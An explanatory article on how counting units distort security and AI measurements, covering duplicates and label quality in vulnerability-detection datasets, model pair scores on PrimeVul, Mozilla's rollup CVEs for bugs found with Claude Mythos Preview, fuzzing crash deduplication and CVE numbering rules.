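A claim that AI can replace someone in a whole job should be based on how many tasks it fully completes. An agent that does 90% of every project may finish none of them, and a person would still have to find and complete what is missing. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research and development, requires a passing solution to meet every threshold. Most runs that ended with a higher score than the human reference solution still missed at least one.

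A partial score is also a better guide to the completion rate when meeting every listed criterion means the job is done. On *iOSWorld* (2026), whose fairly simple phone tasks have about eight criteria each, the share of tasks on which an agent met every criterion was within about 2.3 percentage points of its pass rate from a separate overall judgment. The freelance projects were harder to reduce to a list of criteria.

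Counting full completions can also inflate a model's score if the evaluator uses pass@k. In its tests of multi-step network attacks, OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 11 scenarios under that rule.

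## Duplicate code in vulnerability-detection datasets

Most coding benchmarks that test whether a model can find security flaws use one function, a named block of code, as the counting unit. The model classifies each function in isolation as vulnerable or not. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers from leading conferences and journals and found that 88% defined the task this way.

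The usual score is F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of vulnerable functions flagged, FP the number of safe functions flagged, and FN the number of vulnerable functions missed. Safe functions that the model correctly clears don't affect F1.

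Most examples come from commits (recorded changes to a project's code) that fixed a known vulnerability. BigVul, one of the two most popular datasets in the survey, labels the pre-fix version of a function as vulnerable if such a commit changed that function. It treats the other functions in the same files as safe.

These datasets contain copies because programmers reuse code and because the datasets sample the same projects at several dates. Researchers often split the functions at random into training and test sets, so a test function may have a copy in the training data. If the copy is exact, the model can repeat the label it memorized. The training data may also contain another version of the test function, from before or after its vulnerability was fixed. The two versions have nearly identical text but opposite labels, so memorizing one could mislead the model about the other.

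### How copies inflate a score

Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, measured how duplicate files affect models that complete code or suggest names. Two files counted as duplicates if the names and fixed values in them overlapped enough, so a copy with small edits still counted. By this rule, 5% to 69% of the files in ten popular datasets were duplicates. Allamanis trained models on data that included duplicates, then scored them on test sets with and without copies of the training files.

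| Task | Test set with copies | Test set without copies |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next piece of code | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| Predict the next piece, names only | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| Name variables (JsNice) | 55.0% | 34.4% |
| Name functions (code2vec, F1) | 51.0% | 44.7% |

Duplicates helped models most with names, which are hard to guess and easy to memorize. In a separate test, larger versions of the same model gained more from duplicates than smaller ones did. Duplicates can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as raise every model's score.

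Instead of deleting duplicates, Allamanis suggests dividing each file's weight by its number of copies, so that a group of copies counts as one file. This gives the per-family average, with each group as a family, but a memorized answer still counts as a success. Keeping each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set prevents this.

### Four duplicate rates for BigVul

Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, ran Allamanis's duplicate detector on four vulnerability datasets. They counted two similar functions as duplicates only if both had the same label, since a vulnerable function and its fixed version may differ by just a few lines. They also trained LineVul, a vulnerability detector, and scored it with and without the test functions that had duplicates in the training data. Their score, the Matthews correlation coefficient,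 is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

| Dataset | Functions | Duplicates | Score with duplicates | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 188,636 | 17% | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Devign | 27,318 | 10% | 0.284 | 0.244 |
| D2A | 1,295,623 | 98% | 0.774 | 0.141 |
| Juliet | 253,002 | 84% | 0.909 | 0.814 |

D2A's score fell sharply because of its counting unit, which is a line flagged by an automated code checker. A function with many flagged lines therefore appears many times in the dataset, and each unique function had an average of 57 duplicates. Security teams avoid a similar problem by merging crashes with the same cause into one bug.

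The score on BigVul hardly changed, although 17% of its functions were duplicates. The high scores on this dataset seem to have other causes. When *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability* (2024) removed the spaces at the start and end of each line, which don't affect what the code does, LineVul's F1 on BigVul fell from 0.90 to 0.40 and UniXcoder's fell from 0.86 to 0.26. A simple classifier that Risse and colleagues trained on word counts alone reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, compared with 0.96 for the best published detector.

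BigVul's duplicate rate also depends heavily on what counts as a duplicate. The table includes figures from *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) and *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced PrimeVul.

| What counts as a duplicate | Rate in BigVul | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A before-and-after pair that repeats another pair | 0.08% of pairs | Li and colleagues |
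| A vulnerable test function with an exact copy in the training data, ignoring spacing | 12.7% of those functions | Ding and colleagues |
| A function similar to another with the same label | 17% of functions | Croft and colleagues |
| A function whose code is the same before and after the fix | 94% of the remaining pairs | Li and colleagues |

Li and colleagues combined seven datasets and reduced 304,726 pairs to 100,745. Of the removed pairs, 87% were BigVul functions whose code was the same before and after the fix. These are almost certainly BigVul's safe examples, which the fixes never touched, because removing them left 10,632 BigVul pairs, close to the roughly 10,900 functions that BigVul labels vulnerable. The two-thirds reduction therefore overstates how much of the data was duplicated.

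### How PrimeVul cleaned the data

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul in 2024 by merging BigVul with three similar datasets. They removed spaces, tabs and line breaks from each function and computed a hash, a fingerprint that is the same for identical text. They discarded functions with the same hash before and after a commit, and kept only one function for each remaining hash. This removes exact copies, but a copy with one renamed variable gets a different hash and stays in. PrimeVul's reported copy rate of zero therefore doesn't rule out the near-duplicates that Croft and colleagues counted.

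A function qualifies as vulnerable under either of two rules:

- It is the only function that a security-related commit changed.
- The US National Vulnerability Database names it in a description of the flaw, or names its file, and it is the only function in that file that the commit changed.

The rules exclude many functions that programmers changed only to accommodate a fix elsewhere. Ding and colleagues checked samples of 50 and judged 86% of the labels from the first rule correct and 92% of those from the second. They cite an earlier estimate that 25% of BigVul's labels are correct. Risse and colleagues put that figure at 39%, and Croft and colleagues put it at 54%. Croft's figure is higher partly because his team used a broader definition of a vulnerable function, which included functions that call a vulnerable one.

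The final dataset has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions. The oldest 80% by commit date are used for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing, so that a model doesn't train on later code than it is tested on. Functions from the same commit stay in the same set.

These precautions work only within PrimeVul. Li and colleagues found that 69.8% of PrimeVul's vulnerable functions also appear in DiverseVul, one of its source datasets. A model trained on DiverseVul could therefore have seen much of PrimeVul's test set.

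### From 68% to 3%

Ding and colleagues' best-known result is for StarCoder2, a seven-billion-parameter model. A version trained on BigVul had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul and 3.09% on PrimeVul. The lower score also reflects the change of dataset between training and testing. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 scored 18.05% on PrimeVul.

PrimeVul's test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 safe ones. The published accuracy and F1 figures imply that the model found about 12 of the vulnerable functions and raised about 71 false alarms when trained on BigVul, and found about 85 and raised about 162 when trained on PrimeVul. Flagging every function would give an F1 of 5.2%, higher than the 3.09% of the version trained on BigVul, so that version's low score mainly reflects how rarely it flagged anything.

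PrimeVul differs from BigVul in its duplicates, labels, date split and share of vulnerable functions. Ding and colleagues didn't test these differences separately, so their results don't show how much each contributed to the fall, but two of the effects can be roughly estimated.

Exact copies probably account for little of it. If StarCoder2 correctly flagged every vulnerable BigVul test function that had a copy in the training data, removing those functions would lower its F1 from 68% to about 64%. Removing copied safe functions couldn't lower it further, because F1 doesn't count functions correctly marked safe. Near-duplicates could add to the effect, but Croft and colleagues found almost no change from removing near-duplicates.

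The lower share of vulnerable functions in PrimeVul probably matters more. Vulnerable functions make up about 5.8% of BigVul and 2.7% of PrimeVul's test set. With the same recall and false-alarm rate it had on BigVul, StarCoder2 would have had an F1 of about 56% on PrimeVul. Some of this effect comes from PrimeVul's stricter labels, which left fewer functions marked as vulnerable.

Most of the fall therefore comes from the labels, the date split and other differences between the datasets. *VulValidate* (2026) corrected labels in BigVul and DiverseVul and found that this alone lowered detectors' F1 scores. The date split also changes the mix of flaws in the test set. According to *Two Views, One Fix* (2026), writing past the end of a memory buffer accounts for under 7% of PrimeVul's training examples but over 16% of its test examples. A lower score after a date split may therefore reflect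 less familiar kinds of flaw as well as less leakage.

Li and colleagues trained UniXcoder on BigVul and tested it on BenchVul, a manually reviewed set with equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions and no overlap with the training data. The model scored 0.776 on BigVul's own test set but only 0.519 on BenchVul. When trained on TitanVul, the team's cleaned dataset, it scored 0.584 on TitanVul's own test set and 0.767 on BenchVul. Anyone who chose between the two datasets by their own test scores would have picked the worse one for training. TitanVul has an advantage in this comparison because the same team built it and BenchVul from the same sources.

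### Scoring in pairs

PrimeVul also has a paired test, which matches each vulnerable function with its fixed version if the two share at least 80% of their text. The model classifies one function at a time and gets credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one. This is the all-variants score applied to families of two, and some benchmarks score reworded problems the same way.

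A model that labels every function vulnerable is right about the vulnerable function in each pair and wrong about the safe one. It has 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 67%, but its pair score is zero. A model that labels every function safe also has a pair score of zero.

In 2024, StarCoder2 labeled both versions correctly in 2.3% of PrimeVul's pairs after training on the dataset, and GPT-4 did so in 12.9% when it reasoned step by step. Ding and colleagues described GPT-4's result as no better than guessing, since their random baseline got 22.7%. But random guessing also reverses about a quarter of the pairs, clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the fixed one. GPT-4 reversed only 8.3%, fewer than it got right, so it did slightly better than chance at telling the two versions apart.

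Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, turn this into a net score, the share of pairs a model gets right minus the share it reverses. A model that flags every function with the same probability p gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right and reverses the same share, so its expected net score is zero for any p.

### Recent models

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models on 1,000 pairs from PrimeVul and other sources. The last column gives pair scores from a separate test on 200 PrimeVul pairs, with a margin of error of about five points.

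| Model | F1 | Both flagged | Pair score | Reversed | Net score | Pair score, PrimeVul only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 66.7% | 53.0% | 25.4% | 3.7% | 21.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 53.3% | 17.7% | 1.9% | 15.8% | 9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.1% | 67.0% | 17.3% | 4.7% | 12.6% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 44.3% | 20.7% | 11.2% | 9.5% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 81.9% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 8% |
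| Qwen3-Coder | 52.4% | 41.1% | 10.2% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60.8% | 67.4% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 but only the fifth-highest pair score, because it flags both versions as vulnerable in 82% of pairs. Across six sets of pairs, F1 correlated at 0.86 with how often a model flagged both versions, but at only 0.16 with the pair score. The small Qwen3-8B has a higher pair score than Claude Opus 4.8 but reverses many more pairs, so Opus has the better net score.

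These results don't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Published scores also come from different setups. The 2024 paper lists 564 test pairs, while *Reva* (2026) lists 435 and uses accuracy over single functions as its main score. *MiST* (2026) reports pair scores of 2.8% and 13.5% for the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B in two setups.

Low pair scores are weak evidence about how well AI can find flaws in a whole program. Risse and colleagues reviewed 300 functions that three datasets labeled vulnerable and confirmed that 151 were. They couldn't identify any of the 151 flaws from the function alone. For example, a function that divides by one of its inputs will crash if the input is zero, but the code that calls it may already rule that out. They could also imagine surrounding code that would make 82 of 90 functions labeled safe vulnerable.

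The best result Cichoń and Dmitruk cite on PrimeVul's 435 pairs is 64%, far above any score in their own tests. It comes from a system of several AI agents that first works out how the code is supposed to behave.

### When copies belong in the test

Real software contains a lot of duplicated code, so removing duplicates from a benchmark changes what it measures. A flaw in a popular library can survive in every project that copied the code, and a company may want a tool mainly to find those copies. Allamanis accepts this argument for some uses. JsNice restores readable names in scrambled JavaScript, and its developers reported that users often submit code bundled with common libraries. For those users, the score of 55.0% with duplicates may be more realistic than the 34.4% without them.

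The number of copies in a benchmark is poor evidence of how many a user will encounter. D2A's duplicates, for example, mostly come from how warnings were recorded. Reporting accuracy separately for copied and new code is more useful, because users can then weight the two figures to match their own code.

A list of hashes like PrimeVul's would find exact copies without a language model. Allamanis recommends including a simple lookup method in any comparison. If the lookup does nearly as well as the model, the test probably rewards memorization.

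Paired tests have a similar limitation because half of their functions are vulnerable, a far higher share than in ordinary code. Ding and colleagues therefore also report the share of flaws a detector misses when its threshold allows false alarms on at most 0.5% of safe functions. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 missed 89.6%. On the full test set, that means it found about 72 real flaws and raised up to 126 false alarms. If flaws were ten times rarer, the same detector would find about seven and raise roughly as many false alarms as before.

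## Firefox 150: 271 bugs and three identifiers

Unlike a vulnerability dataset, a search for new flaws in real software has no fixed list of functions to score against. People judge it by how many bugs it finds, so the result depends on what they count as one bug. In April 2026, Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given this model to only a limited group of organizations because it was so good at finding security flaws.

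Outside readers compared the count of 271 with Mozilla's security advisory, the public list of CVE IDs for the release, and found only three IDs credited to Anthropic's researchers. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* took this as a sign that many of the 271 were minor or didn't qualify for a public ID. A commenter on security expert Bruce Schneier's post *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) was also skeptical, pointing out that Mozilla had rated only one of the three high severity.

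### Where the other bugs went

Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explained the mismatch. The CVE program generally expects a separate ID for each independently fixable bug. Mozilla normally follows this practice for bugs that outsiders report, but it groups most bugs that its own staff find into rollup CVEs, single IDs that each cover many separately fixed bugs. Mozilla's own engineers ran the search with Mythos Preview, so the 271 bugs went into rollups. The three credited IDs were for bugs that Anthropic's staff had reported a couple of months earlier, in separate work.

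Firefox 150 has three rollups, which differ in the versions of Firefox they affect.

| Rollup | Bugs | Affected versions of Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-6784 | 154 | 149 |
| CVE-2026-6786 | 107 | 149 and the extended-support version 140 |
| CVE-2026-6785 | 55 | 149 and the extended-support versions 140 and 115 |

The number of rollups therefore depends on which old versions Mozilla still supports, and hardly at all on how many bugs its staff found. The three rollups cover 316 bugs, 45 more than the 271, because Mozilla's staff also found bugs with other AI models, by hand and by fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it crash).

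Mozilla's advisory (2026) lists 43 IDs, of which 40 cover one bug each and three are rollups covering 316 bugs in total. If each bug had its own ID, the advisory would list 356. The rollups contain 89% of the bugs but make up only 7% of the IDs.

Even the count of three credited IDs is uncertain. Anthropic (2026) lists a fourth ID from the same advisory, CVE-2026-6772, on its dashboard of disclosed vulnerabilities, but Mozilla credits that bug to a reporter called "sseehra". That person may work with Anthropic or may have found the bug independently.

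Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla describes the three groups marked "about" as roughly equal.

| How the bug was found | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in Mozilla's own system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |
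| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

So Mythos Preview found about 308 of the 423 bugs fixed that month, or 73%. The headline figure of 271 leaves out the bugs it found in other releases, and crediting it with all 423 would overstate its contribution by more than a third.

### What a high rating means

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The bugs went into rollups whatever their rating, so the lower ratings of about a third of them don't explain the missing IDs.

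Mozilla rates a bug high if normal behavior, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it, and moderate if the victim would also have to take unusual and complex steps. It rates a bug low if it does little harm, such as causing a safe crash. Critical bugs are technically no different from high ones, but Mozilla reserves that rating for bugs that are already public or that attackers are known to be using. In July 2026, for example, Mozilla rated two bugs critical and noted that exploit code for both was public. One of them got its own ID even though a Mozilla engineer had reported it, so the rollup practice has exceptions.

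None of these ratings requires a working exploit, meaning code that uses the bug in an attack. Mozilla's engineers usually rate a bug by its symptoms. If a testing tool reports that Firefox has used memory after releasing it, or has read or written outside the memory it was given, they assume that someone could exploit the bug with enough effort. This saves them from building an exploit and makes them less likely to dismiss a dangerous bug. It also means some of the 180 may be impossible to exploit in practice.

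Even an exploitable bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox. The browser runs web page code in a sandbox, a process with restricted access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker normally needs another bug to escape it. Several of the 12 sample reports Mozilla published describe sandbox escapes that work only if the attacker already controls the sandboxed process. In Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said attackers would also have had to combine an earlier set of bugs with others.

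Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for that earlier set of bugs, which the model had found itself. Anthropic ran the test several hundred times, at a cost of about $4,000. The model succeeded with two bugs, and only in a test setup without the sandbox and some other protections. If only exploits that work against ordinary Firefox counted, the total from this test would have been zero. Mozilla doesn't usually build exploits, so it has no comparable count for the 271.

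### The comparison with Opus 4.6

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the 271 vulnerabilities are over ten times as many as Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier number was 22, so the ratio is about 12. In its February advisory for Firefox 148, Mozilla gave each of the 22 its own ID and credited them all to Anthropic's researchers.

| | Opus 4.6, Firefox 148 | Mythos Preview, Firefox 150 |
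|---|---|---|
| Security bugs | 22 | 271 |
| Rated high | 14 (64%) | 180 (66%) |
| Rated moderate | 7 (32%) | 80 (30%) |
| Rated low | 1 (5%) | 11 (4%) |
| IDs credited to Anthropic in the advisory | 22 | 3, all from separate work |
| All IDs in the advisory | 51 | 43 |

The severity mix is almost the same, so the larger total didn't come from counting more trivial bugs. Anyone who counted only IDs would have concluded that Firefox 150 had fewer security problems than Firefox 148 and that Claude's contribution had fallen sharply. The ID counts differ because Anthropic's staff ran the February search and reported the bugs from outside. If Mozilla's engineers had run it, the 22 bugs would probably have gone into Firefox 148's three rollups, leaving 29 IDs in the advisory instead of 51.

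Both 22 and 271 count security bugs, so the comparison uses a consistent unit. Anthropic had submitted 112 reports in February, but Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* separates the 22 security-sensitive bugs from 90 others. Comparing 271 with all 112 would give a ratio of only 2.4, but most of the 112 were not security bugs.

The search method changed along with the model, however. Anthropic's search with Opus 4.6 took two weeks, began with Firefox's JavaScript engine and covered nearly 6,000 files. Mozilla then built its own system, which ran many searches in parallel, each aimed at a particular file, and tested suspected bugs by trying to trigger them. Mozilla first used this system with Opus 4.6 and found what it called an "impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities, but gave no number. It credits the improvement to both better models and better techniques.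 On the other hand, Mythos Preview probably had a harder task, because the bugs Opus 4.6 found had already been removed from the code.

The April figures offer a somewhat fairer comparison. Mozilla's system accounted for about 308 fixes with Mythos Preview and about 37 with other models, a ratio of roughly eight. That ratio still depends on how much searching each model did, and the other models started earlier, so they may already have found the bugs that were easiest for them. Mythos Preview was very likely much better at finding bugs in Firefox, but neither 12 nor eight measures the improvement due to the model alone.

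### How Chrome counts

Browser makers also differ in how they treat bugs that their own staff find. According to Mozilla, some don't create CVE IDs for these bugs. Google gives them individual IDs in Chrome. Its *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for one July release lists eight consecutive IDs, CVE-2026-17696 to CVE-2026-17703, each for a different bug "Reported by Google". *Life of a Security Issue*, a guide for Chromium, Chrome's underlying code, explains that the security team assigns an ID when a fix ships in a stable release. The guide mainly covers outside reports but describes the process for internal bugs as similar.

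Chrome 149 came out in June with fixes for 429 listed vulnerabilities, 371 of which Google had found itself, according to an article on longform.social. That is ten times as many IDs as Firefox 150 had. The table shows both releases recounted under the same rules.

| Counting rule | Firefox 150 | Chrome 149 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDs as published | 43 | 429 | 10.0 |
| One ID per bug | 356 | 429 | 1.2 |
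| Internal bugs in three rollups | 41 | 61 | 1.5 |
| Outside reports only | 38 | 58 | 1.5 |

Most of the tenfold gap disappears under any consistent counting rule. The remaining difference is poor evidence of which browser is safer, since it also depends on how hard each company looked for bugs.

Google's practice makes it much easier to see when its own searching increases. According to SecurityWeek's *Google's Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI*, the number of bugs marked "reported by Google" rose from a handful per advisory in late March to 16 on April 15, 21 on April 28 and 100 on May 5. A change in how Google assigned IDs could produce a similar jump, but its count of fixed bugs also rose. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. Outside reports rose too, and by March Google had received more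 than in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026).

Statistics that combine several companies' IDs mix these practices. Epoch AI counts high- and critical-severity CVE IDs from 21 organizations, including Google and Mozilla. It found about 2,500 in July 2026, while the record for any month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview was roughly 490. If Mozilla had given each of its 180 high-rated bugs a separate ID, and their ratings in the CVE database had matched Mozilla's, the April count would have been higher by at least 177, over a third of the old record. The increase since April is too large to be an effect of rollups, but a company's share of it may depend as much on its ID practice as on its bugs.

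### From crashes to bugs

Counting bugs requires deciding which crashes have the same cause. Fuzzing can produce thousands of inputs that crash a program, and many of them may trigger the same bug. Researchers usually group these inputs with an automatic rule. One common rule treats crashes as different if the program followed sufficiently different paths through its code. Another compares stack hashes, which are identifiers computed from the chain of functions that were running when the program crashed.

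In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees and colleagues checked these rules against actual fixes. The path rule counted 57,142 crashing inputs as unique, but nine patches fixed them all. If each patch fixed one bug, the rule overcounted the bugs more than 6,000-fold.

Stack hashes still overcounted bugs, though by less than the path rule. A bug that produced 500 "unique" crashes in a trial under the path rule would produce about 46 stack hashes. Stack hashes could also merge different bugs, since about 16% of the hashes from one bug's crashes also appeared in another bug's crashes. In five cases, a bug's only crash had the same hash as a crash from a different bug, so merging by hash would have discarded the only evidence of that bug.

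These errors can distort comparisons between tools. A fuzzer called AFLFast found many more "unique" crashing inputs than AFL, the tool it was based on, but was only slightly more likely to find more bugs in a given run. Under the path rule, a tool scores higher if it triggers the same bug in more ways, even though programmers have no more bugs to fix.

The February search of Firefox also went through this step. While Anthropic's researchers were checking and reporting their first bug, Claude Opus 4.6 found 50 more "unique crashing inputs", and nobody yet knew how many bugs they represented. The later figures of 112 reports and 22 security bugs are safer to use because Mozilla's engineers had reviewed the reports.

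### Anthropic's ten thousand

Anthropic's May update also reported that the company and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month, an average of about 200 per organization. The partners were mostly searching their own software through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving defenders early access to the model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were high or critical.

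Mozilla announced its 271 bugs after fixing them, while Anthropic's 10,000 is a count of findings. A finding starts as a candidate, and someone then has to confirm it, fix it and publish an advisory. Anthropic hasn't broken down the 10,000 by these steps, saying that details could put users at risk before patches are widely installed. It did publish such figures for a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The May figures for all severities come from the dashboard, as quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). The November column also includes other Claude models' findings.

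| Step | High or critical, May 22 | All severities, May 22 | All severities, November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed | 1,094 | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 75 | 97 | 629 |
| Published advisories or identifiers | 65 | 88 | 733 |

The drop from 6,202 candidates to 1,094 confirmed bugs is mostly due to a review backlog. By May, reviewers had checked only 1,752 of the candidates that the model rated high or critical. They judged 91% of these to be real bugs and 62% to be both real and that serious. Anthropic applied the 62% rate to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious bugs. That projection is reasonable if the reviewed candidates were typical, but too high if reviewers started with the most convincing ones.

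The same rate would reduce the partners' 10,000 to about 6,200. That discount is appropriate only if the partners were counting the model's unreviewed ratings, rather than bugs whose existence and severity they had already confirmed. A figure between 6,200 and 10,000 therefore seems a sensible reading of the headline, although the rate for the partners' software may differ from the rate for the open-source projects.

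The low number of fixes is weaker evidence against the headline than it might seem. The 75 fixed bugs were 1.2% of the 6,202 candidates but 14% of the 530 that Anthropic had reported, and maintainers couldn't fix bugs they hadn't been told about. Many maintainers were also short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code can move faster. Anthropic's business customers used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, so the open-source fix rate is a poor guide to how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

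The steps also don't form a simple sequence. Anthropic sends some maintainers, at their request, findings that no outside firm has checked, so "reported" isn't a stricter category than "confirmed". Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* notes that only 467 of the 1,596 findings reported by May had been through validation. In November the unchecked share was still 63%.

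The unit in the last row changes between May and November. The 88 in May were fixed vulnerabilities with at least one public identifier, while the 733 in November are identifiers, made up of 230 CVE IDs and 503 from GitHub's advisory system. One finding can have both kinds, and maintainers can get an identifier before they release a fix, so identifiers can outnumber fixes. A few findings have two CVE IDs, including one in the FreeBSD operating system that combines two flaws in a single attack. A rollup, by contrast, puts many bugs under one ID.

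Reported findings can include duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before review, and its rate of confirmed findings includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix. In November the company lowered its total of reported findings, mainly because many turned out to duplicate its other findings. It can remove duplicates only within its own records. Garrity found cases where maintainers appeared to have released a patch before Anthropic reported the bug, and in one case the security company AISLE had already found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Adding Anthropic's total to other organizations' totals would count such bugs more than once.

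## CVE totals: who assigns the identifiers and by what rule

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset drawn from the CVE program's public records, shows 47,801 CVEs published in 2025 and 109,348 in 2026 by December 5. November 2026 had 17,223, more than all of 2020. People often treat the number of new CVE IDs as a measure of how many security flaws software has, or of how fast AI is finding them.

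Hundreds of CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue CVE IDs, and each decides what counts as one vulnerability within its own area. Many CNAs make the affected software, while others are researchers or national response teams. The total rises when people find more flaws, but also when a CNA starts assigning IDs to flaws that were already public.

### When two flaws get two IDs

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) has been in force since August 25, 2026. Its main test is whether vulnerabilities are "independently fixable". An older version, MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, explains that two bugs pass this test if a programmer could fix one alone, even if the programmer fixes both at once.

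| Situation | IDs |
|---|---|
| Two flaws are separately fixable | Two |
| One flaw occurs only when the other does | One |
| The CNA is unsure whether the flaws are separately fixable | One |
| Several products share the vulnerable code | One |
| Several products have the same flaw in different code | One per product |
| The CNA is unsure whether the products share the code | One per product |

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigns fewer IDs when it is unsure whether flaws can be fixed separately, and more when it is unsure whether products share the flawed code. If someone reports three flaws in how two image programs, a viewer and an editor, open files, the number of IDs depends on what the CNA can find out about the fixes and the code.

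| | Programs share the code | CNA is unsure about the code |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws are separately fixable | 3 | 6 |
| CNA is unsure about the fixes | 1 | 2 |

Three organizations can follow the CVE rules and still issue different numbers of IDs for the same flaws. The company that makes both programs can read the source code. If it finds three separate mistakes in one shared library, it issues three IDs. A research firm that has only the finished programs may be unsure whether the flaws are separate and whether the programs share code, so it issues two IDs, one for each program. A second firm might work out that the flaws are separate but not whether the programs share code, and issue six, three for each program.

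Usually only one CVE Numbering Authority's (CNA's) count reaches the public list. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the software's maker, gets the first chance to assign IDs. If the flaw is already public and that CNA doesn't respond within 72 hours, the program has another CNA assign them. CNAs can merge or split IDs later.

The rules let each CNA decide what "independently fixable" means. They recommend separate IDs for separately fixable flaws but don't require them, which leaves room for rollup CVEs like Mozilla's. They do require a single ID for a flaw in shared code.

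Both rules for doubtful cases appear in *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), which the research institute HSSEDI wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security. The aim was to issue IDs faster. HSSEDI estimated that if CNAs stopped investigating cases of shared code, they would overlook about six a year, any of which could give one flaw several IDs. The number is probably much higher now, with more than 100,000 CVEs a year.

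The paper also describes the older rule, which assigned IDs by type of vulnerability. If one person reported five flaws of the same type in the same version of a product within a day, they shared one ID. Today they would get five if each could be fixed separately. The institute wanted to drop the old rule because experts disagreed about how to define a type and identifying a flaw's type took a lot of research. The program had switched by 2018, so totals from before and after the switch use different units.

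The August 2026 revision gave new guidance on matters such as insecure default settings and duplicate requests but kept the same test for separate IDs. It is therefore unlikely to explain much of the rise since August.

### Slightly different totals for 2025

The table adds up Epoch AI's monthly figures, which go by the date a record was published.

| Year | CVEs | Rated high or critical | No severity rating |
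|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,647 | 7,297 | 41% |
| 2023 | 28,312 | 10,357 | 20% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | 17,567 | 6% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | 19,605 | 6% |
| 2026, to December 5 | 109,348 | 54,696 | 6% |

Other sources give slightly higher totals for 2025. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) quotes 48,185 from the researcher Jerry Gamblin, and Quinn's *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers* (2026) gives "more than 49,100". The highest figure is less than 3% above the lowest.

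Some of the difference comes from when people count, because CNAs can reject a published record, for example if it duplicates another. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) counted 20,293 CVEs from January to April 2026. Epoch AI counted 20,264 from the same public records seven months later, with a slightly lower figure for each month. Rejections probably account for the missing 29. At that rate, they would remove only about 70 records from the 2025 total, too few to explain the whole difference.

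Dates are another likely cause. The year in a CVE ID can be the year of disclosure, the year the record was published or the year a CNA reserved the number, so the number of IDs starting with "CVE-2025" differs from the number of records published in 2025. Gamblin's 2025 figure also drew on the US National Vulnerability Database, which may use different dates or inclusion rules for some records.

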